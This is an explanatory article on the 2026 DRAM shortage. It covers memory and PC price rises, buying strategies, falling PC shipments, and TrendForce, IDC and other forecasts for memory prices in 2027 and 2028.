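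Individual listings can also be misleading. Meikuio, the site that published Pritchard's article, reported an Intel Arc B580 at $600 on Newegg, more than twice its $249 launch price. The seller was a third party using Newegg's marketplace, so $600 is what a reseller hoped to get for a card in short supply.

People who buy a games console instead of a PC also face higher prices. Burke and colleagues note that Microsoft raised the price of its Xbox consoles by $100 to $150 in August. The company attributed the increase to memory and storage costs, which it said had risen more than 2.5 times and which it expected to double again by autumn 2027.

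### The name "RAMpocalypse"

English-language technology sites often call the shortage the "RAMpocalypse". The word was in use by February 2026, when PCGamesN's *RAM prices could have already peaked, hints new data* (2026) used it for a series of reports by 3DCenter, a German hardware site, on the prices of memory, graphics cards and storage.

Other writers use "RAMpocalypse" more loosely. TechRadar's *Best RAM deals 2026* (2026) describes shopping for memory "with the RAMpocalypse in full swing", and Hale (2026), in *The RAMpocalypse has led global PC shipments to drop 20 percent*, blames it for falling PC sales. Tom's Hardware's August article uses "RAMageddon" instead, as does ComputerBase's *RAMageddon*, a German collection of articles that defines the word as the memory crisis that began in autumn 2025. Both words are press labels for high prices and their consequences, and neither has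 a technical meaning.

### Buying now or waiting

If TrendForce's October forecast is right, people who need memory would do better to buy now. A 20% increase would raise the price of a $435 kit by $87, to $522. If the forecast is wrong and the price falls 25%, waiting a year would save $109, but someone who needs the memory would go without it that whole time to save about $2 a week. Someone who only wants a faster PC eventually would lose little by waiting.

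Even if the price halved, the kit would still cost about $218, twice as much as in autumn 2025. Jakobi also notes that shops usually take several months to pass on lower contract prices.

Advice to wait has already failed once. In February, PCGamesN suggested holding off for a few months because prices seemed to have peaked. There was some basis for this, because 3DCenter's figures for Germany showed no increase for DDR5 so far that month. Prices for the 20 DDR5 products it tracks then fell 7.2% on average, as Notebookcheck (2026) reported. But by June, German DDR5 prices had reached 419% of their July 2025 level, according to Khan (2026), in *DDR5 Memory Prices Continue To Spiral Upwards In Germany*. (The headline says 419% higher, which would be a much bigger rise.)

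In the United States, the cost of following that advice depended on how long people waited. The Corsair kit cost $410 in February and about $425 in June, but by 5 December it cost $160 more than in February.

Advice not to wait can be wrong as well. BottleneckPC argued in November that waiting for Black Friday was a worse idea for memory than for any other PC part, and on the 19th it found that prices hadn't changed for the sales. Five days later, *These are the four cheapest 32GB DDR5 memory kits we've found* (Roach, 2026) reported savings of up to $110. The cheapest kits in early December cost about $50 less than BottleneckPC's November price, though part of that difference may be because BottleneckPC counted only kits sold by Amazon or the manufacturer.

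Another reason to be careful about waiting is that some kits now cost less in shops than PC makers pay for similar memory. At September's average contract price of $133 for an 8 GB DDR5 notebook module, 32 GB would cost $532, about $100 more than the cheapest desktop kit. The gap is wider for DDR4. Two 8 GB modules would cost $296 under contract, while a 16 GB kit cost $130 at retail.

Notebook and desktop modules differ, but they use the same kinds of chips. The cheap kits probably either contain chips that module makers bought earlier at lower prices or come from shops that are cutting their margins because so few people are buying. If module makers are using up old stock, retail prices could keep rising for a while after contract prices stop. If weak demand is the reason, shops may have to keep offering discounts.

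Chip makers' predictions are a poor guide to how long to wait before buying. TechRadar's *RAM to see 'meaningful price increases' before 2026 is out* cites an employee of the Chinese flash maker YMTC who said the company expected at least three more years of shortage. YMTC benefits if customers believe that and buy early.

### Ways to spend less

The simplest way to save money is to buy less memory. Choosing 16 GB instead of 32 GB saved $240 in November, and many games and everyday programs still run well with 16 GB. Some people already seem to be buying less. Tom's Hardware reports that average memory capacity fell for the first time and that the use of 64 GB fell 18% in a year, according to data from CPU-Z, a program that identifies a PC's components.

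A builder can also install one 16 GB module now and add a second later. The processor normally reads from two modules at once, so using only one halves the maximum rate at which it can fetch data. The loss matters less for processors with a large cache, such as AMD's X3D models, because they read from memory less often. ComputerBase has tested single modules with several AMD and Intel processors. The second module will be cheaper than the first if the October forecast is wrong, but otherwise it may cost more, or the builder may not find a matching one.

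People with a DDR4 machine can keep it and replace only the processor or graphics card. Wood calls this the "escape hatch" for owners of AM4 motherboards, which take AMD's older processors. If memory gets more expensive, they avoid buying DDR5 at its highest price, and if it gets cheaper, they can switch later. The main risk is needing more DDR4, because makers are phasing it out and its price could stay high even if DDR5 gets cheaper. Any DDR4 they buy also won't fit their next PC.

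Building a new PC around DDR4 is less attractive. DDR4 costs less than DDR5, but Tom's Hardware advised against new DDR4 builds in January because suitable processors and motherboards were becoming hard to find. A builder could save about $150 on memory but end up with a PC with few upgrade options.

Used modules are a reasonable choice because they have no moving parts and rarely wear out, and a free test program can find most faults overnight. Buyers still face risks such as fake labels and sellers who won't accept returns. Used prices tend to follow new ones, so a used kit is worth buying only if it is clearly cheaper than the cheapest new one. The buyer can probably resell it later without losing much if the October forecast is right. If prices fall, the kit will lose resale value, but the buyer will have risked less money than on a new one.

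A ready-made PC can now be cheaper than its parts bought separately, as Warwick found in July. Large PC brands may still be using stock from before the latest price increases. Their advantage will shrink as they replace that stock, so buying early makes sense if TrendForce is right. Even if the forecast is wrong, the buyer will have a complete PC at a fair price for the time. The specifications matter, because some ready-made PCs have only one memory module or a motherboard with few free slots.

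Bundles offer a similar discount to people who still want to build their own PC. In spring 2026, Tom's Hardware found an eight-core AMD processor with 32 GB of DDR5 for $650 at Newegg, $349 less than the two cost separately. The Corsair 32 GB kit cost about $425 at the time, so the discount covered most of the price of the memory. But the deal saves money only for people who wanted that processor anyway or who can resell it.

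## Will falling PC sales ease the shortage?

Falling PC sales could ease the shortage in 2027, but only if PC makers' demand for memory shrinks faster than the supply memory makers allocate to them. High prices put off some buyers, so PC makers need fewer chips, and their demand could fall enough to match supply. Sales have already fallen a long way, but it is less certain that the memory PC makers don't buy will stay in the PC market.

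### How far PC shipments have fallen

PC makers shipped 62.7 million computers worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, 20.1% fewer than a year earlier, according to IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026). The year-earlier figure was 78.5 million, according to Silva's *IDC report shows worldwide PC shipments dropped 20.1% in Q3 2026* (2026).

That drop overstates how much demand has weakened, because shipments measure what makers send to shops and distributors, not what people buy. Makers and shops had stocked up early in the year to avoid price increases, and IDC found that shops and distributors spent the third quarter selling those stocks. Shipments fell only 7% over the first nine months of 2026, according to 快科技's summary of IDC's data.

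On 2 December, Hunt reported in *The cheap PC is becoming an endangered species* (2026) that IDC forecast a further 11.2% fall in shipments in 2027. The table shows the forecast as given in TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026). The totals for 2025 and 2028 are calculated from the percentages.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC shipments (millions) | 296 | 255 | 227 | 236 |
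| Change from previous year | – | -13.9% | -11.2% | +4.0% |

For 2026 to end 13.9% down after a 7% fall in the first nine months, fourth-quarter shipments would have to be about a third lower than a year earlier. The fall would be that large partly because the last quarter of 2025 was unusually strong. Ubrani and Bouchard (2026) reported in *2025 Holiday PC Shipments Exceed Expectations as Vendors Accelerate Inventory Purchases* that shipments rose 9.6% that quarter, partly because brands and buyers were stocking up before memory prices rose.

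IDC has become much more pessimistic about 2027. In February, IDC (2026) expected the market to be flat in 2027. TrendForce, which counts only notebooks, has become less pessimistic about 2026. In March, it predicted that shipments would fall 14.8% that year. In September, TrendForce's *Improved CPU Supply Narrows 2026 Global Notebook Shipment Decline to 9.4%* (2026) reduced the predicted fall to 9.4%, and attributed the change partly to easier processor supply and early buying. Early buying takes sales away from later quarters.

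### How memory raises the price of a PC

When the memory in a PC costs more, the retail price usually rises by more than the added cost, because brands and shops set their margins as percentages. For example, if the brand keeps 15% of its selling price and the shop keeps 10%, an extra $100 in parts adds $131 to the retail price.

TrendForce's *Rising Memory and CPU Prices Could Push Mainstream Notebook Prices Up* (2026) applied this reasoning in March to a notebook that cost $900 in early 2025. Memory and the solid-state drive normally made up about 15% of the cost of its parts, but TrendForce expected them to exceed 30% in the first quarter of 2026. If everyone kept the same margins, that increase would raise the retail price by more than 30%. More expensive processors would bring the total rise to nearly 40%, for a price of almost $1,260.

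By September, the same calculation gave a price of $1,620, an increase of about 80%. The processor, memory and drive had gone from 45% of the cost of the parts to 68%, which roughly supports that result. If the parts originally cost $100, the other parts made up $55 of that. If they still cost $55 and are now 32% of the total, the total is $172, an increase of 72%. For the increase to be 80%, the other parts must also have become about 5% more expensive.

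Actual prices have risen much less. IDC's average PC price was about 20% higher in the first three quarters of 2026 than a year earlier. Brands were still using parts they had bought cheaply, and some accepted lower margins or sold notebooks with lower specifications. TrendForce warned that the cheaper parts were running out, so the prices of new models would increasingly reflect current part prices.

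IDC expects the increase to reach 34.8% worldwide in the fourth quarter. *Bis zu 30% teurere Smartphones und Laptops* (Brecher, 2026) gives a figure of 60.5% for Windows notebooks in North America. Brecher describes both increases as having already happened, but the quarter isn't over, so 快科技 must be right to present the worldwide figure as a forecast.

These averages also rise when cheap models disappear, even if no model gets more expensive. The effect may be large, because IDC expects manufacturers to concentrate on expensive models. In June, IDC (2026) said competition from Apple's MacBook Neo was keeping some low-cost notebooks on sale, but it still forecast that average prices would rise 17% in 2026.

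IDC expects the average PC price to rise another 15.7% in 2027. Given its shipment forecast, buyers would spend about 3% more in total for 11% fewer computers. PC makers would therefore still have money to bid for memory, although cloud providers' budgets are growing much faster.

### How much memory goes into each PC

Manufacturers can also respond to high prices by putting less memory in each computer. *Notebook shipments expected to decline 13%* (Kao, 2026) quotes TrendForce's Boyce Fan as saying in June that brands were lowering the specifications of entry-level notebooks. Itdaily's *IDC expects sharp decline in PC sales* reports that IDC also expected lighter configurations. The average memory capacity of CPU-Z users' computers fell this summer, which is consistent with these reports.

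But Fan also said that brands were putting more emphasis on midrange and high-end models, which usually have more memory. Suppose a brand sells ten notebooks, four with 8 GB and six with 16 GB, for a total of 128 GB. If it stops selling two of the 8 GB notebooks, its shipments fall 20%, but the memory it needs falls only 12.5%, to 112 GB. If it also cuts two of the 16 GB notebooks to 8 GB, it needs 96 GB, 25% less than the original total.

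So memory demand can fall either more or less than PC shipments. The PCs most likely to disappear from the market are those with the least memory.

### TrendForce's two October forecasts

On 8 October, TrendForce's *Rising Costs Threaten Notebook Demand in 2027* (2026) predicted that the effect of higher costs on demand would replace limited supply as the notebook market's main risk in 2027. It expected shipments to fall by a low-single-digit percentage. The fall could reach the high single digits if processor and memory prices stayed high and brands passed on more of the cost, according to Evertiq's *Rising component costs could push notebook shipments lower in 2027* (2026).

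Two weeks later, TrendForce's DRAM report forecast that the supply of PC memory would shrink. The two forecasts are compatible if the shortage now affects PC brands mainly through the price of memory. A brand may be able to buy all the memory it needs for its notebooks but find too few customers willing to pay for them. The scarcity would then be causing the weak demand, so weak demand wouldn't mean that the scarcity is over.

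The two releases are less consistent on supply. The 8 October release warned that growth in PC DRAM supply could remain limited, which suggests TrendForce still expected some growth. Two weeks later, it forecast a fall. TrendForce's notebook releases refer readers to its display researchers, while its memory analysts write the DRAM reports, so the two teams may have used different assumptions.

### Would the remaining memory be enough?

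Suppose PC makers needed 100 units of memory in 2026 and received them all. If PC shipments fall 11% and each PC has the same amount of memory, PC makers will need 89 units in 2027. Memory would become scarcer only if they received fewer than 89.

The table repeats the calculation for different forecasts and memory sizes. It uses 3% and 8% as examples of TrendForce's "low" and "high" single digits, and treats the firm's notebook forecasts as if they covered all PCs.

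| Fall in shipments | Memory per PC up 5% | Memory per PC unchanged | Memory per PC down 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (TrendForce's main forecast) | +2% | -3% | -13% |
| 8% (TrendForce, if brands pass on more of the cost) | -3% | -8% | -17% |
| 11.2% (IDC) | -7% | -11% | -20% |

A 5% cut in supply would therefore make memory scarcer under TrendForce's main forecast. Under IDC's forecast, PC makers would still have more than they needed, unless memory per PC rose by much more than 5%. If brands also reduced memory per PC by 10%, there would be enough under either forecast.

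If PC demand falls as IDC forecasts, the shortage would worsen only if memory makers sharply cut the share of DRAM that goes to PCs. Assuming PCs received 20% of DRAM output in 2026 and total output grows 24%, that share would have to fall below about 14% for supply to shrink faster than demand. TrendForce's summer forecasts did not imply a cut that large.

However, PC makers didn't receive all the memory they wanted in 2026. If they needed 100 units and got only 90, the gap would just close if their needs fell to 89, but a 2% cut in supply would reopen it. Putting less memory in each PC would reduce their needs further.

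IDC's forecast also reflects supply as well as demand. If a brand can't get memory for a notebook, it can't ship the notebook, even if a customer wants it. IDC named supply constraints as one cause of the third-quarter drop. Any part of the 2027 fall that results from shortages won't help ease them.

### Unsold PCs and smaller memory orders

Unsold stock reduces demand for memory further, at least temporarily. If a maker ships 100 notebooks but already has five in a warehouse, it needs memory for only 95 new ones. Makers with spare memory chips can also use those first.

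There are signs that this is happening. In a release carried by TechPowerUp on 11 November as *Mounting Finished-Goods Inventories Prompt Some PC OEMs to Adjust Memory Procurement Plans*, TrendForce said that growing stocks of finished computers had led some PC makers to change their memory orders for 2027. With stocks rising and sales falling, most of those changes are presumably cuts. In early October, PC brands were still buying memory aggressively.

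At the end of November, TrendForce (2026) also reported that sellers on the spot market were lowering their quotes to clear stock and still finding few buyers. The average price of the basic DDR4 chip fell about 1% between 25 and 27 November. Many spot buyers make memory for consumers, so weak PC demand would show up early in the spot market.

Unsold stock could make some computers cheaper for a while. IDC's Jitesh Ubrani said in October that shops and distributors were worried about having too many PCs. He said this could lead to promotions, but not to prices anywhere near those of a year earlier. Brecher reports that IDC expects no attractive deals by Christmas 2027, because manufacturers will have used up the memory and drives they bought cheaply.

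### Servers can take what PCs don't use

When PC brands order fewer DDR5 chips, memory makers can sell the rest to server customers. LPDDR chips and finished notebook modules are harder to redirect, so a sudden fall in PC orders could still leave some sellers with too much stock for a few months.

If PCs use a fifth of all DRAM, an 11% fall in their demand would free about 2% of total output, which is comparable to the 2026 shortfall of 1% to 2% that TrendForce estimated. But if the supply for servers and HBM grows 27% from its 51% share, as TrendForce expected, that growth would use about 14% of 2026's output, about six times what PCs would free.

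Recent events suggest that servers would quickly absorb any memory that PC makers stopped buying. Some cloud providers began cutting their server memory orders in the fourth quarter of 2026, and TrendForce found that other providers could quickly take the supply they gave up, according to 凤凰网's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026). Those other providers would probably take memory freed by the PC market too, as long as their own demand held up. TechSpot reports that IDC expects much of the industry's new capacity to go to AI and server customers first, because they are more profitable.

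Memory makers might still keep some output for PC customers in case AI demand falls, but probably not at low prices.

### Postponed purchases

Some people who didn't buy a PC in 2026 will need one later. TrendForce reported in March that more consumers were waiting to see how prices would change, and 新浪科技's *IDC：2026年全球PC出货量2.55亿台，同比下降13.9%* (2026) notes that buyers of entry-level computers may postpone or abandon a purchase.

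The rebound that 快科技 expects in 2027 or 2028 could be large. IDC's forecasts for 2026 and 2027 total about 110 million fewer PCs than if shipments had stayed at their 2025 level. If buyers made just a tenth of those missing purchases in a single year, they would add 11 million PCs, or about 5% of IDC's forecast for 2027.

Many of the missing purchases, though, were made early rather than postponed. In 2025, worries about tariffs led manufacturers to ship more PCs than they had planned, and the end of support for Windows 10 persuaded many people to replace their computers. Those buyers may not need another PC for years. Other people bought in early 2026 to avoid later price increases, and Evertiq reports that TrendForce expects these purchases to weaken replacement demand.

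IDC expects little rebound in PC sales in 2027 and a 4% recovery in 2028, which is only about 9 million PCs. A large drop in memory prices could bring buyers back sooner, but their orders would use some of the extra supply and limit how far prices fall.

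## How has the outlook for 2027 changed since October 2026?

TrendForce still expects DRAM prices to rise in early 2027, but it now thinks they may level off in the second half of the year and fall in 2028. It lowered its outlook in late November, after some Chinese cloud providers cut their memory orders. The new forecasts are for DRAM in general, and TrendForce doesn't appear to have repeated or withdrawn its October forecast that PCs will get less memory.

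### TrendForce's November releases

At a roadshow in Seoul on 18 November, TrendForce forecast how much conventional DRAM prices would rise in each quarter of 2027. The table shows the figures EconoTimes reported, and its last column compounds them.

| | Rise from previous quarter | Price level (Q4 2026 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2027 | 5% to 10% | 105 to 110 |
| Q2 2027 | 3% to 8% | 108 to 119 |
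| Q3 2027 | 0% to 5% | 108 to 125 |
| Q4 2027 | 0% to 5% | 108 to 131 |

Prices would therefore be 8% to 31% higher at the end of 2027 than at the end of 2026. An 8 GB notebook module that costs a laptop maker $150 now would cost between $162 and $196.

The next day, TrendForce forecast that flash prices would fall in 2027. Chinese cloud providers had cut their server drive orders by more than North American providers had increased theirs. In July, DRAMeXchange had expected flash supply to loosen only in the second half of 2027. TrendForce now expects flash contract prices to stay flat or fall by up to 5% in the first quarter and to keep falling from the second quarter, according to 金融界's *TrendForce预测2027年DRAM产值1.15万亿美元 合约价涨幅逐季放缓* (2026).

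Chinese order cuts affected DRAM much less. Early in the fourth quarter, some Chinese providers began to reduce the server DRAM they planned to buy for 2027 outside their long-term agreements, but North American providers quickly bought what they gave up. On 25 November, TrendForce therefore still expected DRAM to stay scarce throughout 2027, with price rises that shrink each quarter and may stop in the second half. *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (2026), from the Japanese technology blog すまほん!!, describes TrendForce's releases of 25 and 27 November in detail.

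TrendForce also lowered its forecast for DRAM revenue in 2027 to $1.153 trillion, which would still be 69% more than in 2026. Adding flash brings the forecast for the whole memory market to about $1.57 trillion. In May, TrendForce's *Agentic AI Drives Structural Expansion in Memory Demand* (2026) predicted a little over $1.28 trillion, so TrendForce must have raised its DRAM forecast during the summer before lowering it.

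The growth rates in the November release also imply that memory sales in 2026 will reach about $1 trillion, 13% more than TrendForce estimated in May. The bank UBS came closer at the start of July, when it forecast $992 billion, according to *UBS doubles its DRAM price forecast as memory demand outpaces supply* (Zafar, 2026).

On 27 November, TrendForce extended its outlook to 2028 and described two scenarios. In the base case, contract prices for every type of DRAM start to fall in the first quarter of 2028, because output keeps growing strongly while growth in server shipments slows. In the bear case, server shipments already slow in 2027, and companies throughout the supply chain run down their stocks. Conventional DRAM prices would then start falling in the fourth quarter of 2027 and fall faster in 2028.

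### Why 2027 will still be more expensive than 2026

Prices rose so much during 2026 that the average for 2027 will be higher than the average for 2026 even if they stop rising now. Based on the midpoints of TrendForce's quarterly figures, the price of conventional DRAM at the end of 2026 is about 27% above the year's average. A company that buys the same amount every quarter would therefore pay about 27% more in 2027 if the price stayed where it is. With the rises TrendForce forecast on 18 November, it would pay 37% to 54% more.

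Even in the bear case, PC memory would cost more on average in 2027 than in 2026. TrendForce gave no figure for the fall at the end of the year, but if prices rose by the lowest forecast amounts until the third quarter and then dropped 10%, the 2027 average would still be about a third higher than the 2026 average.

TrendForce's revenue forecast of 25 November suggests that it has moved toward the lower end of its price range. If DRAM revenue grows 69% and output grows by the 24% that TrendForce forecast in July, the average price of all DRAM rises 36%. That average includes HBM, whose price TrendForce expects to more than double, so conventional DRAM must rise by less than 36%. The range TrendForce gave a week earlier started at 37%. The two forecasts would agree if TrendForce now expects output to grow more slowly, but the figures are equally consistent with flat prices in the second half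 of 2027. In that case, prices would end the year only 8% to 19% higher than they started.

If shops passed on the same percentage increases, the 32 GB kit that costs about $435 in early December would cost $470 to $570 a year later, or at most about $517 if prices stayed flat in the second half of 2027.

### Does the new outlook apply to PCs?

Server modules make up nearly half of conventional DRAM by TrendForce's August estimates, so a forecast for conventional DRAM mainly describes the server market. PC memory could get more expensive while the average conventional DRAM price stays flat, or the reverse.

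The price of PC memory might rise faster than the average if makers keep moving capacity to servers. It might also rise more slowly, because PC brands are running out of customers who will pay more. In July, TrendForce noted in DRAMeXchange's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) that PC and phone makers were reaching the limit of what they could afford. In November it again said that they had little room to absorb further increases.

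Smaller price rises are consistent with the October forecast that PC memory supply will shrink, because prices can level off if PC sales fall as fast as the supply of memory. The reason TrendForce gave in September for PC shortages, that memory makers were favoring servers, also still holds. The Chinese cloud providers gave up memory that they hadn't reserved under long-term agreements. PC brands and module makers have the best chance of getting this part of the supply, but other cloud providers took it first.

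The timing makes it hard to say whether TrendForce would make the same PC forecast today. The Chinese cuts began early in the fourth quarter, so they were probably under way when TrendForce published its report on October 21. But its analysts may not have known how large the cuts were, and they didn't publish their lower revenue forecast until five weeks later.

In its November outlook, TrendForce forecast that contract prices would fall in 2028 for all types of DRAM, including PC memory, as its base case.

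Buyers of older chips are also getting some relief. The largest makers are concentrating on servers, and the Taiwanese makers Nanya and Winbond are filling part of the gap this leaves in consumer DRAM. TrendForce normally uses "consumer DRAM" for memory in products such as televisions and routers, and counts PC DRAM separately. The extra chips may help people who need DDR4, but they do little for buyers of DDR5.

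### The spot market in late November

The spot market weakened at the same time as TrendForce's forecasts. The average spot price of the basic DDR4 chip fell from $43.21 on 25 November to $42.71 on 27 November. According to TrendForce's daily notes, sellers were lowering their quotes, but most buyers expected prices to fall further.

Trading had been slow since at least early September. Sellers were still holding out for high prices then, according to TrendForce's *Memory Spot Price Update* (2026). By late November they had started to accept lower prices.

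Even so, the spot price was still about 55% above the October contract price of $27.50 for a DDR4 chip of the same capacity and layout. At the average pace of those two days, the 36% fall needed to reach that level would take about 15 weeks of trading, though two days are too few for a real projection.

Memory makers usually find it harder to raise contract prices when the gap between spot and contract prices narrows. When chips are much cheaper under contract, a buyer will accept a moderate increase to keep the contract. As the spot price falls, the buyer has a better alternative and the maker gains less by holding out. The late November prices therefore fit TrendForce's forecast of smaller contract increases. They don't yet point to falling contract prices, because buyers would still pay much more on the spot market.

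The fall in memory spot prices in spring 2026 did not predict contract prices, which kept rising, steeply in the second quarter and more slowly in the third. Tom's Hardware's *After jumping 2,200% over the last twelve months, DDR4 spot prices fall* reported that a 16-gigabit DDR4 chip fell about 5% in a month to around $74, and the DDR5 equivalent fell by a similar percentage to about $37. TrendForce had also called the spot market soft in September 2025, only weeks before contract prices began to rise sharply.

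Taiwanese memory companies attributed the spring dip to weak consumer demand rather than a turn in the whole market. They also said spot prices take one to two months to affect shipments, according to a report that TrendForce's news site summarized at the end of March. The companies had a motive to say this because they had stock to sell, but they turned out to be right. If the same delay applies now, the weak trading of late November should start to affect shipments around January.

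One reason to take the latest dip more seriously is that some cloud providers have been cutting their memory orders. In the spring, cloud providers were about to order far more than TrendForce had expected.

### How long others expect the shortage to last

Memory makers expect the shortage to last longer than other forecasters do. SK hynix, which considers its DRAM effectively sold out through 2029, predicts that 2027 will be the worst year and that the shortage will last until 2030. Samsung said in October that the shortage would continue in 2028. Kota Nosaka, president of Micron's Japanese subsidiary, also expected the market to tighten further in 2027 and 2028. EconoTimes published his forecast the day after TrendForce warned of falling prices.

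The makers know their own order books and factory plans better than any outside analyst, but they also gain if customers believe them. A cloud provider that expects scarcity until 2030 is more likely to sign a five-year agreement now, at current prices and with a large deposit. Module makers have a similar interest. They include Team Group, whose account supported the forecast of a worse 2027 shortage in Han's September article.

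Research firms disagree about the outlook for 2027. IDC expects no easing until late 2028. Counterpoint expects smaller price increases until the first quarter of 2027 and stable prices around the middle of the year, which is close to TrendForce's base case. The Chinese firm Sigmaintell expects the gap between supply and demand to narrow in 2027. Research firms sell their forecasts to both buyers and sellers of memory, so they have less reason than a memory maker to skew them in one direction.

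第一财经's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026) links to a 24 November report that Goldman Sachs had sharply cut its target prices for Samsung and SK hynix shares, though it thought DRAM supply in 2027 might be the tightest in 15 years. These judgments are compatible because a share's value depends on profits long after 2027, and Goldman was cautious about 2028.

The Chinese broker GF Securities lowered its 2027 DRAM price forecast because of the Chinese order cuts, according to EconoTimes' *GF Securities Lowers 2027 DRAM Price Forecast Amid Some China Order Cuts* (2026). It has also made the most specific forecast for 2028. Its analyst Jeff Pu expects the price to peak at $16 per gigabyte in 2027 and halve to $8 in 2028, according to TechRadar's *Memory prices could start to fall in 2028* (1 December). In Pu's best scenario for buyers, the price falls by up to 75%. GF still prefers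 the shares of Micron, SK hynix and Samsung, so forecasting lower memory prices doesn't obviously serve its own recommendations.

GF's $16 is hard to apply directly to PCs. Laptop makers were already paying about $16.60 per gigabyte for DDR5 modules in September, so GF is probably averaging over several types of memory. The percentages are more useful. A 75% fall would bring today's $435 kit down to about $109, roughly what a cheap kit cost in autumn 2025. That explains why TechRadar's article mentions a return to "pre-AI pricing", but Pu doesn't consider this extreme case the most likely.

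| Forecaster | 2027 | 2028 and later |
|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | Worst year of the shortage | Shortage until 2030 |
| Samsung | Shortage | Shortage continues in 2028 |
| IDC | No easing | Easing in late 2028 at the earliest |
| Goldman Sachs | Possibly the tightest supply in 15 years | Cautious |
| TrendForce | Smaller price rises, perhaps none in the second half | Prices fall |
| GF Securities | Price peaks | Price halves |
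| Counterpoint | Prices stable around midyear | – |
| Sigmaintell | Gap between supply and demand narrows | – |

The forecasters disagree less about 2027 than the table suggests, because SK hynix and Goldman describe how hard memory is to get, while TrendForce and Counterpoint describe how fast its price changes. Memory can be extremely scarce even in a year when its price stops rising, because the price may already be high enough to discourage additional buyers. The main disagreement is about 2028, when SK hynix and Samsung expect customers to still be competing for too little memory, while TrendForce and GF expect prices to fall.

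TrendForce has predicted a price drop too early before. In July 2025, it saw a growing chance that contract prices would fall in the first half of 2026. It expected tariffs to discourage consumers and expected companies to invest more cautiously, and it noted that buyers had built up large stocks. Instead, conventional DRAM prices almost doubled in the first quarter of 2026.

Some of TrendForce's reasons are similar to those in 2025, but its supply forecast now strengthens the case for a fall in prices. In 2025 it expected supply growth to slow, which would have supported prices. It now expects supply to grow strongly through 2028, so prices could fall without a collapse in demand.

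### Will AI companies keep spending?

The forecasts differ most on how much AI companies will spend. In September, Morgan Stanley expected global cloud providers to invest $1.2 trillion in 2027, with more than half going to memory, according to a headline from 第一财经. That is at least $600 billion, or 38% of the memory market that TrendForce forecasts for 2027. If cloud providers spent 10% less on memory than planned, the market's revenue would be about 4% lower. For comparison, TrendForce estimated the 2026 DRAM shortage at only 1% to 2% of demand, although it expected the gap to widen in 2027.

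TrendForce named several things that could slow this spending. One is the result of the US midterm elections in November, which may affect how quickly companies can build data centers. Another is a cut in Nvidia's financial support for "neoclouds", smaller companies that specialize in renting out AI processors. Many neoclouds depend on outside money to buy their servers, so with less support they would order fewer servers, which contain both HBM and ordinary DRAM.

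The third is export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency responsible for them, has introduced a rule that limits the advanced AI chips available to data centers that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. Chip factories also need BIS's permission to deliver certain advanced chips they make for Chinese designers. TrendForce thinks these rules could hold back DRAM demand in Asia, because a company that can't get AI processors has no use for the memory that goes with them. TrendForce said Chinese providers cut their orders for server drives because they were worried about a shortage of these processors. They probably cut DRAM orders for the same reason.

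The big American providers are less exposed to these rules, but their budgets also have limits. In its July forecast, UBS assumed memory prices high enough that the largest providers would have to return to the capital markets to pay for their projects. Companies that borrow to build need lenders to stay confident, and higher memory prices make each data center more expensive to finance.

The orders have held up so far. Evertiq reported on 1 December that DRAM revenue reached a record in the third quarter, and that SK hynix's grew fastest among the three largest makers. But that quarter ended before the Chinese cuts began, so the figures can't show whether demand has weakened since.

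### How quickly will supply grow?

Samsung argues that the industry's investment in 2027 will hardly increase output in 2028. TrendForce expects output to grow strongly in 2028, partly because memory makers will fit more memory on each wafer. Both could be right, because much of the output in 2028 will come from factories that makers started building before 2027.

Chinese factories could add more DRAM than the large makers assume. In mid-November, EconoTimes reported that most of China's planned DRAM expansion should be available within two years and could push contract prices down, though limited access to equipment could delay it. Falling flash prices may also increase DRAM supply by giving Samsung and SK hynix a reason to convert more flash lines, as Samsung is already doing at Hwaseong. A conversion that starts in 2027 would probably add little memory before 2028.

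### Are buyers ordering more than they need?

Buyers in a shortage often request more than they need and keep larger stocks in case the next delivery is late. Both look like real demand to a memory maker, so a maker that relies on its order book can overestimate how long a shortage will last.

Suppose a company keeps eight weeks' worth of memory in stock and decides to keep twelve. To build up that stock over a year, it has to buy about 8% more than it uses. If it goes back to eight weeks the following year, it buys about 8% less than it uses, so its purchases fall by about 14% even though its use of memory hasn't changed. If many companies cut their stocks at once, a small shortage could become a surplus, as happens in TrendForce's bear case when the whole supply chain does so.

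Nobody outside the industry knows how much of the current demand is of this kind. It could be a lot, because memory makers describe unfilled requests far larger than the shortage TrendForce estimates.

This autumn's events can support either view. North American providers quickly bought the memory that Chinese providers gave up, which suggests they were short of it. But they may also have bought it to build up reserves, in which case they would need less later. Take-or-pay contracts make cancellations more expensive, but the Chinese providers cut only purchases outside their long-term agreements, where backing out costs much less.

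Some large buyers are still trying to secure more memory. In mid-November, EconoTimes relayed a South Korean newspaper report that Apple and Samsung were close to a multi-year DRAM supply agreement starting in 2027. If Apple signs, it will have a more secure supply for its phones and computers, and smaller PC brands will have to compete for what remains. Signing would also suggest that Apple considers a shortage a greater risk than being tied to a contract when prices fall.
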